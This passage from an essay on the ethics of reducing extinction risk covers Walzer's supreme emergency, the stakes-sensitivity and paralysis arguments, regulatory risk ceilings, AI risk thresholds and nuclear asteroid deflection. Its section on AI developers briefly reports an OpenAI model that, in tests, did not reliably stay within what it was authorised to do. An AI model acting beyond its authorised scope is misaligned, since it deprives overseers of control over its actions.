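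Walzer wrote about war, but his two main conditions, that the danger be extreme and imminent, can also serve as a moral test for preventing extinction, separate from the law on the use of force. Extinction is clearly extreme enough, but even on Ord's figure of about 1.8% for the decade, it isn't imminent in the way Britain's defeat seemed to be. The example measure also fails the necessity test, because it will almost certainly make no difference and a government could reduce the risk in cheaper ways that kill nobody.

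Suppose instead that an asteroid will hit Earth next month, and the only rocket that can stop it will drop debris on a town and kill 1,000 people. If the launch is likely to work, it meets both of Walzer's conditions and the requirement of necessity. The deaths would also be a side effect, which most deontologists find easier to justify than deliberately bombing civilians.

But a strict requirement of imminence could delay action until it is too late. An asteroid might be twenty years away but possible to deflect only this year. It would be reasonable to count the last good chance to act as an emergency, even if the disaster is distant. Someone could then argue that the world must stop a dangerous technology before it spreads, but they would still have to show that the disaster was likely and that their measure would probably prevent it.

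*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether the exemption should be neutral, meaning that our enemies could use it too. Neutrality is a strong reason not to extend the exemption to tiny risks. States are rarely close to catastrophic defeat, but almost any state could find some one-in-a-million danger to humanity and use it to excuse killing civilians.

### Whether high stakes override constraints

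Greaves and MacAskill think that even people who reject consequentialism, the view that only results matter, should usually give priority to the far future. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises. The first is that we ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. The second is that the most important decisions people face today, such as a donor's choice of charity, meet all these conditions.

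This argument is more limited than the claim that high stakes override constraints. An earlier version from 2019 made roughly that claim, which Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle and describes as the view that constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. The 2021 argument could support spending $50 billion on the example measure, but it doesn't support killing 1,000 people, because a serious constraint applies.

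In a footnote to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the French Revolution's good long-term effects could have justified the guillotine. They answer that constraints against atrocities may be absolute or nearly so. They add that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good, and that France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

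Mogensen uses Jones's case to reject the Stakes Principle. Each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so with enough viewers, finishing the match would produce more good than freeing Jones. We should still free him, so a very large total benefit does not always create a duty.

A defender of the principle might deny that the viewers' enjoyment could add up to more than Jones's suffering. Mogensen answers with a series of comparisons. Saving many people from pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than saving Jones. Saving many more people from slightly milder pain still is better again, and enough of these steps lead to sparing a vast number of viewers some annoyance. If each result is better than the one before, then sparing the viewers must be better than saving Jones.

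The same steps don't show that we ought to leave Jones there. If we ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, it doesn't always follow that we ought to do A rather than C. Suppose a train is about to kill five people. We ought to divert it towards one person, killing her, rather than let the five die. We ought to let the five die rather than push her in front of the train, which would stop it but leave her with severe injuries. Yet if the choice were between diverting the train and pushing her, she would be better off if we pushed her.

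On Bostrom's figures, the example measure saves ten billion lives in expectation, but that total is made up of a one-in-a-million chance for each of an enormous number of possible people. If reasons to act don't add up across people as value does, the reason to act can be weak even when the total is huge. A commenter on *In defense of stakes sensitivity* makes this point and credits it to Mogensen.

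The essay defends the 2021 argument against the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who thinks we must help others often enough but have no general duty to do the most good. It describes someone whose finger is already on a button that would send a robot to save a drowning person. Refusing to press it because this wouldn't advance music would be indecent. Perhaps he could instead press a button that supports the arts, but not if the first button would prevent a genocide. The example is a good argument for considering the stakes when helping is easy and violates nobody's rights. But the button is certain to work, so the example doesn't show how much weight to give a one-in-a-million chance.

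Mogensen thinks the main difficulty is instead that our choices affect who will exist. He imagines Hiroko, whose child will be born blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. He argues that waiting would be better but may not be a duty, since the first child isn't worse off for having been born. Improving the far future may likewise be better without being owed to anyone. Greaves and MacAskill object that the same reasoning could remove much of the duty to fight climate change, because most of its victims aren't yet born and climate policy will affect who they are.

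### The paralysis argument

Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that if standard, strict constraints against harm cover distant effects, they imply that we should do as little as possible. Everyday actions have such effects. A trip to the shops can delay other drivers by a few seconds, which may change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child and their descendants will help some people and harm others.

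The central step, which *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) quotes, is that we have no more reason to expect benefits than harms from an action's indirect effects. Suppose the trip eventually prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 1,000 others. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the result is

1,000 − (2 × 1,000) = −1,000.

The trip is therefore wrong. Staying at home would also affect who lives and dies, but we would only have allowed those deaths, so they count for less.

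Mogensen and MacAskill call this conclusion absurd. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to help others, with a focus on the long term. People who work to improve the far future can expect to do more good than harm, and if the difference is large enough, the extra weight given to harm no longer rules out their actions. People would then have a reason to adopt longtermism because of the same constraints that seemed to protect them from it. Even so, this reasoning wouldn't automatically justify killing 1,000 people whose deaths the government can foresee.

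A less demanding answer is to judge actions by people's prospects beforehand. As far as anyone can tell, the trip to the shops is as likely to help any given person as to harm them, so nobody has a complaint, whereas the people living beside a military target clearly do. But a deontologist who gives this answer must also accept that people have no complaint about a measure that kills 1,000 people at random if it improves everyone's chance of survival.

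Deontologists could also limit the constraint to harms that don't depend on other people's later choices. Shopping would then be permissible, and the example measure would still violate the rights of the 1,000. But if breaking the treaty led another state to start a war, the government wouldn't count as having killed the people who died in it. It could weigh their deaths against the lives it hoped to save, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

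## Fixed limits set in advance

Regulators who license chemical plants, reactors and aircraft set a ceiling on risk in advance, rather than deciding for each project how many deaths its benefits could justify. A project that exceeds the ceiling must become safer or stop. The ceiling protects people somewhat as a right does, because benefits to others don't normally override it. But it still lets people impose risks below that level, even though those risks might kill someone.

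### The limits in use

| What the limit covers | Highest tolerated probability |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker, UK | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public from an imposed risk, UK | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site, UK | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Damage to a reactor's core, US | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Large release of radioactive material, US (proposed only) | 1 in a million per reactor per year |
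| Any one failure that would stop an airliner flying and landing safely, US | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Escape of an unsterilised particle from a Mars sample | 1 in a million |

The UK figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE sorts risks into three bands. Risks above the limits are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. An individual risk of death below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for further precautions. A risk that small adds very little to a person's chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Between these bands, people may run a risk for its benefits, provided they have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

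HSE sets a ceiling on risk because cost-benefit analysis puts no upper bound on it. Most people think some risks are intolerable, either because harm is too likely or the consequences would be too extreme. But HSE thinks that fixed limits on their own push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and excessive spending. It therefore uses a fixed limit for the highest risks. For risks below that limit, it mainly compares costs with benefits.

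The limits on individual risk seldom determine decisions. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 farm and forestry workers and 1 in 390,000 service workers died at work. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. Deaths had been rare, but a public consultation supported the change.

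The 50-death limit comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgment rather than on a calculation of the value of fifty lives.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, started instead from the dangers people already face. Under its goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and cancer. The NRC treats the core-damage figure as a subsidiary goal. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met that figure, a core would suffer damage somewhere about every 23 years, although containment might still protect the public. The proposed ceiling on large releases was never adopted. NRC (1998) recounts that the agency's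 staff studied it and concluded that they couldn't write a workable version. The ceiling would have been stricter than the goals it was supposed to serve.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes aviation's figure from official guidance of 1988. The figure is based on accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That suggested a target of one per ten million flight-hours for all the systems together. Regulators then assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible failures of this kind and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight-hours.

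The Mars limit comes closest to existential risk, since a Martian organism might conceivably spread on Earth. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle larger than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre below one in a million. This limit applies to a release, and a disaster is much less likely because the particle would also have to carry something alive that survived on Earth and did serious harm. If the chance of that were also one in a million, the chance of disaster would be below one in a trillion.

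### How far cost can excuse a risk

British law requires people to reduce risks in the middle band until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the meaning of this phrase to a 1949 case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. Under that ruling, a mine owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever creates the danger, who may have to take a precaution that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

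The courts haven't said how large a disproportion counts as gross, and HSE has no formula. But HSE reports some rules of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. HSE's withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites where a major chemical accident could happen, starts this multiple at one and raises it as the risk approaches the ceiling, with a suggested maximum of ten.

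HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. The second judgment holds only if the explosion is likely enough. If a life is valued at £1.65 million, HSE's figure for 2008, and costs can be up to ten times the benefit, £1 million is worth spending if it saves at least 0.06 lives in expectation. This requires about a 1 in 2,500 chance of the explosion over the life of the plant. If the chance were lower, the operator could refuse to pay.

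Some judges think the test asks too much. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, reports that Lord Mance criticised it in Baker, a 2011 case about factory noise, as an unjustified addition to the wording of the law. HSE's guidance still uses the test.

If a government applied a gross disproportion factor of ten to the example measure, counting only American lives and without discounting, the price threshold would rise from $3.9 billion to $39 billion, still less than the $50 billion cost. If people throughout the world paid only for their own safety, the same factor would raise their combined threshold from $14 billion to $140 billion, more than the measure costs. Gross disproportion can therefore change the decision, but counting future generations has a much larger effect. Replacing the 8.2 billion people now alive with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives multiplies the threshold by more than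 a million.

The court's test compares risk with money, time and trouble, and offers no guidance on the 1,000 deaths. For such harms, HSE separately asks its staff to weigh any new risk a precaution creates against the risk it reduces.

### Extending the 50-death limit to extinction

An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. If a ceiling on killing everyone had to meet the same average, the highest tolerable probability would be

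0.01 / 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹²,

or 1.2 in a trillion a year. That is one extinction every 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this rule is a straight line with a slope of −1, meaning that ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the probability. HSE's withdrawn guidance used such a line to extend the 50-death limit to other accidents at chemical sites. A steeper line would reflect the view that one accident killing a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents killing one person each. With a slope of −2, which Dutch regulators have used for industrial sites, ten times as many deaths require a hundredth of the probability, and the ceiling becomes

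(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 8.2 billion)² ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻²¹ a year.

The same guidance mentions research questioning whether a formula should include this extra aversion to large accidents, and favoring expected deaths instead. But extinction also prevents future lives, which is another reason to set its ceiling below 1.2 in a trillion. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, even the gentler line gives a ceiling of one in 10¹⁸.

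HSE didn't design its limit for risks like extinction. It says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extinction would kill 164 million times as many people as the accident the limit describes. Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that people misuse the ordinary targets too. The extended figure shows only what consistency with the Canvey Island decision would require if deaths simply added up.

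Even so, current estimates of extinction risk are so far above the ceiling that its exact value hardly matters. The superforecasters' 0.13% chance of extinction per decade is about 100 million times the ceiling. If a laboratory added one in a million to the risk over ten years, the same amount that the example measure removes, it would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 82,000. Anyone who would allow such a laboratory to operate needs to explain why its neighbours deserve less protection than the people of Canvey Island.

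### Compton's "three in a million"

People often cite the first atomic test as a case in which someone set a ceiling on the acceptable risk of destroying the world. In 1942, physicists planning the bomb wondered whether its heat might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million. The calculations apparently met this limit, and the Trinity test took place in July 1945. Nautilus retells the story from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck.

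About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. That is 700,000 times the yearly average implied by the 50-death limit. The three-in-a-million figure is also hard to reconcile with Compton's remark, which Buck also reported, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity. That sounds like a limit of zero, and Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

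The evidence for the story is weak. Buck's article appeared fourteen years after the test, and later accounts depend on it without agreeing on what Compton said. The science journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower. In his version, Compton calculated the odds and then approved the test, so the number is an estimate of the danger and may never have been a limit set beforehand. According to Physics Today, Compton instead recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that he and Oppenheimer had wanted further experiments to confirm that the air couldn't ignite. At the time, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclear reactions occurred.

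Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that the figure had ever existed. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that when another physicist, H. C. Dudley, repeated it in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been slightly more cautious just after the war. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) described public concern about it as "very well taken". But Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* reproduces an interview in which Bethe said he had been completely certain before the test.

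Trinity is a poor precedent for any particular numerical limit. Compton may never have set one, and if Bethe was right, there was no risk of igniting the atmosphere to accept. The people building the bomb also judged whether it was safe to test, with no outside regulator to overrule them, and the same problem arises with AI.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that AI developers and regulators adopt risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, like those in aviation and nuclear power. Developers have generally preferred capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. These are easier to test, but a developer may set them without working out how much risk they allow.

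Koessler and colleagues want developers to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable and then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm. It would work backwards through those steps to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless it added safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Ten groups a year try to make a weapon, and one in a hundred of those that succeed would carry out such an attack. The model may therefore raise each group's chance of making a weapon by at most

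0.0001 / (10 × 0.01) = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill at which the model's help would make that much difference. If a hundred groups are trying, the permitted increase falls to 0.01 points, and the company needs a much lower capability threshold. The result can't be more reliable than the guess about how many groups there are.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds but not to determine them. They still expect risk thresholds to have several benefits. A company that has set its limit in advance will find it harder to argue later that whatever risk it discovered is acceptable. It can also apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and divide its safety budget accordingly.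 But a risk threshold also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

Someone also has to decide how far the benefits of AI can justify a higher limit. Jones's cut-offs rise with those benefits, while the British limits apply whatever the benefits are. Koessler and colleagues leave the question open, but they think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide.

### What developers and governments have done

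At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless mitigated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks based on model capabilities. Koessler and colleagues noted that these companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely it was to do so.

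Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is a clear case of competitive cost changing a limit. The argument for the change is serious, because a pause by one company removes little risk if a less careful rival builds the same system a few months later. But every company in a close race can make that argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. A chemical firm faces the same temptation, which HSE removes by holding the firm's competitors to the same limit.

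Developers have still restricted or withheld models for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI released a restricted version to other customers, so the threshold led to safeguards but didn't stop the release. Later that month, the company dropped its plan to release a successor in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Both decisions responded to what the models could do or had done, which is easier to establish than a probability of catastrophe.

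Governments have mostly left companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", but the accompanying 2025 code of practice calls for developers to define their own criteria for accepting risks. An American executive order used a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting requirements until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and external auditors, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026).

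### The charge that developers weakened the limits

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They say technologists have used a supposed arms race with China and speculation about existential risk to replace established safety limits with looser ones, especially for military AI.

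Their model for setting a limit is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, about the risk people accept in daily life. He suggested that designers aim for 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. He based these figures on dangers people already live with, so they are indirect evidence of what the public accepts, and none of those dangers could kill everyone at once. Starr also thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and let others decide about them.

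Khlaaf and West contrast this with AI companies' language. Engineers grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed, and the highest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A developer's claim that its model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" includes no such number and doesn't define a catastrophe. A "safety case" is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a limit in one specified use. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework used one to help set the limit.

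The charge is strongest on who decides the limit. Anthropic changed its pledge ten months after the paper appeared, which it could do because it had set the limit itself. The claim that developers have weakened established limits is less accurate, because no regulator had set a limit on deaths from general-purpose AI. The paper mostly describes a failure to apply the limits that other industries have to meet.

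Khlaaf and West also reject existential risk as a reason for weaker standards, but they could have gone further. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone should want a much lower risk limit than the one for a chemical plant, as the line from the 50-death limit indicates. That belief supports weaker limits only if losing the race would be even more dangerous.

### Creating a risk and reducing one

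For a decision like the example measure, the main weakness of a ceiling is that it governs who may create a risk but doesn't determine how much to give up to reduce an existing one. HSE can refuse to let a chemical plant open, but asteroids and naturally evolving viruses can't be regulated this way, and no regulator has authority over every AI developer and nuclear state.

HSE requires operators to reduce existing dangers above its limits almost regardless of cost. If governments treated humanity's whole extinction risk this way, they would have to fund the example measure and hundreds more like it, and the risk would still be far above the ceiling. They would end up close to Bostrom's conclusion without counting future lives. The rule works for a chemical plant because the operator can eliminate the risk by closing it, but humanity has no such option.

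A government with a limited budget also has to choose between measures, which HSE's framework deliberately doesn't cover. When HSE considers new safety equipment for the railways, it may not ask whether the same money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for ministers. A minister considering the example measure has to compare it with other uses of the $50 billion, such as pandemic defences or hospitals, and a ceiling can't be used to rank these options.

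Ceilings are more useful for judging the harm that the measure itself would do. If its 1,000 deaths fell at random on the world's population over ten years, each person's risk would be 1 in 82 million a year, far below what HSE treats as broadly acceptable. If the victims were the neighbours of a bombed laboratory, their risk of death would be close to 100%, thousands of times the limit for members of the public. HSE would let emergency workers briefly exceed the limits to save lives, but unlike the neighbours, they accepted the risk when they chose their job.

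Suppose that breaking the treaty made a war slightly more likely, and so added two in a trillion a year to the risk of extinction. A regulator who strictly applied the extended ceiling to this new risk would have to forbid the measure, even though it would remove 50,000 times as much risk as it created. If she made an exception because the net effect was good, she would be comparing costs and benefits again, with no fixed limit on how much risk a good enough purpose could justify.

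## Whether damaged norms create new risks: nuclear explosives against asteroids

Breaking a treaty could make war more likely, and a war could kill far more people than the example measure saves. The extra risk in the calculations so far was an assumption. Researchers have tried to estimate the actual risk in one case, the debate over whether governments should be ready to push an asteroid away from Earth with a nuclear explosive. Being ready would lower one danger to humanity and might raise another, which risk analysts call a risk-risk tradeoff.

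### When only a nuclear explosive would work

An asteroid on course to hit Earth will miss if something changes its speed slightly, years in advance, so that it crosses Earth's orbit a few minutes early or late. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give the change in speed that shifts an asteroid by the radius of the Earth as

3.5 centimetres per second ÷ T,

where T is the number of years between the push and the expected impact. With ten years' warning, 3.5 millimetres per second is enough. With one year, the push has to be ten times as strong.

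The simplest way to push an asteroid is to crash a spacecraft into it. NASA tried this in 2022 with a 500-kilogram spacecraft called DART, which hit an asteroid about 170 metres wide at 6.6 kilometres per second. Byers and Boley estimate that such a collision changes the asteroid's speed by about a millimetre per second. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 200 times the mass, so even with ten years' warning it would take some 700 spacecraft like DART to make it miss Earth.

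A nuclear explosive would go off a short distance from the asteroid and vaporise part of its surface. The vapour would shoot away like rocket exhaust and push the asteroid in the opposite direction. *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) compares this method with crashing spacecraft into an asteroid about 560 metres wide. A one-megaton device weighing 550 kilograms would change the asteroid's speed by 6.5 to 16.5 centimetres per second. The colliding spacecraft would have to weigh about 606 tonnes in total to change it by 6.7 centimetres per second.

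Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) report in *Enabling planetary defense* that experts widely consider nuclear explosives the only method now available against objects more than two kilometres wide or discovered at short notice. Other methods could become available. Kendal and colleagues describe fast projectiles that would break an asteroid into pieces small enough to burn up in the atmosphere, and *Enhanced Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Large Potentially Hazardous Asteroids* proposes using space rocks to hit an asteroid harder than a spacecraft alone could.

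A nuclear explosive doesn't help if the notice is too short. In a 2021 planning exercise, an imaginary asteroid was six months from impact, and the planners found that no space mission could launch in time. Existing nuclear missiles wouldn't work because they can't escape Earth's gravity. A government that wanted protection against late discoveries would need to keep a suitable spacecraft and rocket ready, as well as a warhead.

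### How much risk the surveys have left

Asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, according to Byers and Boley. Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*, compares the effects of an impact to a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Astronomers have found 854 objects of this size that come near Earth and suspect that dozens more exist. Kendal and colleagues say that none of the known ones appears on course to hit Earth in the next century.

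Finding an asteroid doesn't move it, but it replaces an average risk with knowledge of where that particular object is going. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids, the remaining risk is

(1 / 500,000) × 0.05 = 1 in 10 million a year.

Over ten years this comes to one in a million, the same as the risk reduction from the example measure.

Being ready with a nuclear explosive would remove only part of this risk, because it would help only if astronomers noticed the asteroid in time, other methods were inadequate, and the device worked. If all three conditions held in one case out of ten, readiness would lower the annual risk by 1 in 100 million. Comets add somewhat to this benefit, because astronomers often discover them only months before they pass, and so do smaller asteroids that can devastate a region. Koplow reports that astronomers have found only about 43% of the estimated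 25,000 objects wider than 140 metres.

The risk from asteroids looked larger twenty years ago. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons*, written soon after a 2007 NASA report favoured nuclear explosives, considered asteroids more than 400 metres wide. Before the searches began, astronomers expected one to hit every 100,000 years. After they had found 37% of them, they expected one of the rest to hit every 160,000 years, and the article predicted one every five million years once they had found 98%. It concluded that the need for nuclear devices would virtually disappear after 2020.

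In December 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 and initially gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled this out, as they had for the asteroid Apophis, which in 2004 seemed to have a 2.7% chance of hitting in 2029. YR4 was much too small to threaten humanity, but it tested the two international groups that the United Nations has endorsed for such emergencies. Kendal and colleagues describe the public result as the activation of "a plan to make a plan". Nobody had settled who would act or who would have to approve the action.

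### What the treaties forbid

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, under water or in outer space. Byers and Boley report that the negotiators added "any other nuclear explosion" so that nobody could avoid the ban by calling an explosion peaceful. The United States, Russia, Britain and India are parties to the treaty. Byers and Boley argue that customary law now also binds China and France, which are not parties.

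The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is narrower than the 1963 treaty. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space, but it doesn't forbid sending one through space. A state could therefore argue that it may launch a device straight at an asteroid, but not that it may keep one in orbit. Palmer (2025) names the Outer Space Treaty as the obstacle to a nuclear version of the DART test, but the 1963 treaty is a much clearer obstacle.

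Kendal and colleagues suggest that the 1963 treaty may not cover explosions in deep space, because its purpose was to keep radioactivity out of the human environment. That reading is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which names outer space and bans every kind of nuclear explosion. Green (2018), in *Planetary Defense*, thinks that using a nuclear explosive against an asteroid is probably, but not self-evidently, unlawful.

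A state that faced a real asteroid threat would have several legal options for using a nuclear explosive against it. The UN Security Council can pass a resolution that overrides other treaties, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. Parties can withdraw from the test ban if it endangers their supreme interests. A state could also break the treaty and plead necessity, which requires that it had no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger. Byers and Boley take this plea seriously, while Koplow doubts that it applies. Few governments would resent a state for using a nuclear explosive if doing so had prevented a global catastrophe.

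The tradeoff is harder before anyone has found an asteroid on course to hit Earth. Testing a nuclear device, building a stock of them for this purpose or stationing one in space would affect how other states behave from the first year, but the benefit might not come for millions of years.

### How readiness could make war more likely

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars think a taboo helps to explain this. In *Weapons of Mass Protection?*, Smetana (2019) argues that presenting nuclear explosives as a way to save the planet makes them seem more acceptable, although they could themselves destroy civilisation. States have used peaceful purposes as a cover before. In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, which many governments saw as a breach of the norm against spreading nuclear weapons. Koplow supports keeping the nuclear option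 against asteroids, but says that breaking the taboo would be "dreadful".

The asteroid threat also gives nuclear states a reason to keep their warheads. Koplow notes that opponents of a world without nuclear weapons already use this argument. For now it probably has little effect. In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015), the risk analyst Seth Baum wrote that a separate stock for use against asteroids deserved serious consideration and didn't seem likely to interfere with disarmament. According to a summary by Lasrick, Baum had in mind 10 or 20 devices, compared with the thousands in military arsenals. His 2021 paper *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* found that using nuclear explosives against asteroids would conflict with disarmament only if the world's arsenals became far smaller than they are now.

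In the 1990s, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a different worry, known as the deflection dilemma. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. Asteroids on course to hit Earth are extremely rare, but many others pass fairly close. Byers and Boley expect a handful of asteroids about a kilometre wide to pass within ten times the distance of the Moon over the next decade. At five per decade, about 250,000 would pass for each one that hit, so deliberately redirecting just one in 250,000 into Earth would double the natural risk.

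But misuse would be far harder than defence. Making an asteroid hit the Earth when it would otherwise pass at ten times the Moon's distance, or about 600 Earth radii, would take roughly 600 times the push needed to make a direct hit miss. The asteroid would take years to arrive, astronomers in many countries could watch it coming, and one a kilometre wide would also do great harm to the attacker. A state with nuclear explosives has quicker ways to destroy an enemy. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues against making this danger a priority, and Kendal and colleagues say that practical constraints have mostly discredited it.

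Even an attempt at deflection made in good faith could harm people. Before astronomers know exactly where an asteroid will hit, they can map a corridor of possible impact sites across several countries. Too weak a push might move the impact from one of these countries to another. Byers and Boley consider whether the second country could lawfully attack the launch site to prevent this.

### Baum's tradeoff analysis

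*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) was the first detailed attempt to compare these dangers. Baum considers a nuclear deflection programme worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from asteroids by more than it raises the risk from violent conflict. He assumes that governments will also use other deflection methods, so nuclear explosives would help only against the largest and most imminent asteroids, which are very rare but very destructive.

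Baum also considers how a programme to use nuclear explosives against asteroids might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in war. He finds that even the direction of the effect is unclear, because nuclear weapons make major wars more destructive but may also deter states from starting them. If deterrence matters more, a programme that slowed disarmament could make the world safer. People who are sure that disarmament reduces risk will therefore interpret the same evidence very differently from people who trust deterrence.

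The paper reaches no firm conclusion about the overall tradeoff. Baum himself thinks nuclear deflection will tend to increase the total risk, a judgement he repeats in a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs. He says he has low confidence in this and that later work may point the other way. He thinks the paper's main value is its framework, and that seems right. Four years earlier he had been fairly favourable to keeping a small stock of nuclear devices, and his view changed without any nuclear war or asteroid impact in between.

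Baum also warns that a state could mistake an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack and retaliate against an enemy that had done nothing. He lists seven explosions between 1990 and 2018 that could have caused this. The last, over the Bering Sea, released 173 kilotons of energy, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event. Better detection, with prompt warnings to military commanders, lowers the risks from both asteroids and war, so it should come before any nuclear programme.

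### The case for keeping the option

Supporters of the nuclear option mostly argue that nothing else would work in the worst case. Koplow thinks no legal commitment should prevent action truly necessary to save the planet. According to Green, most scientists now seem to consider a nuclear explosion the best or only response in extreme cases.

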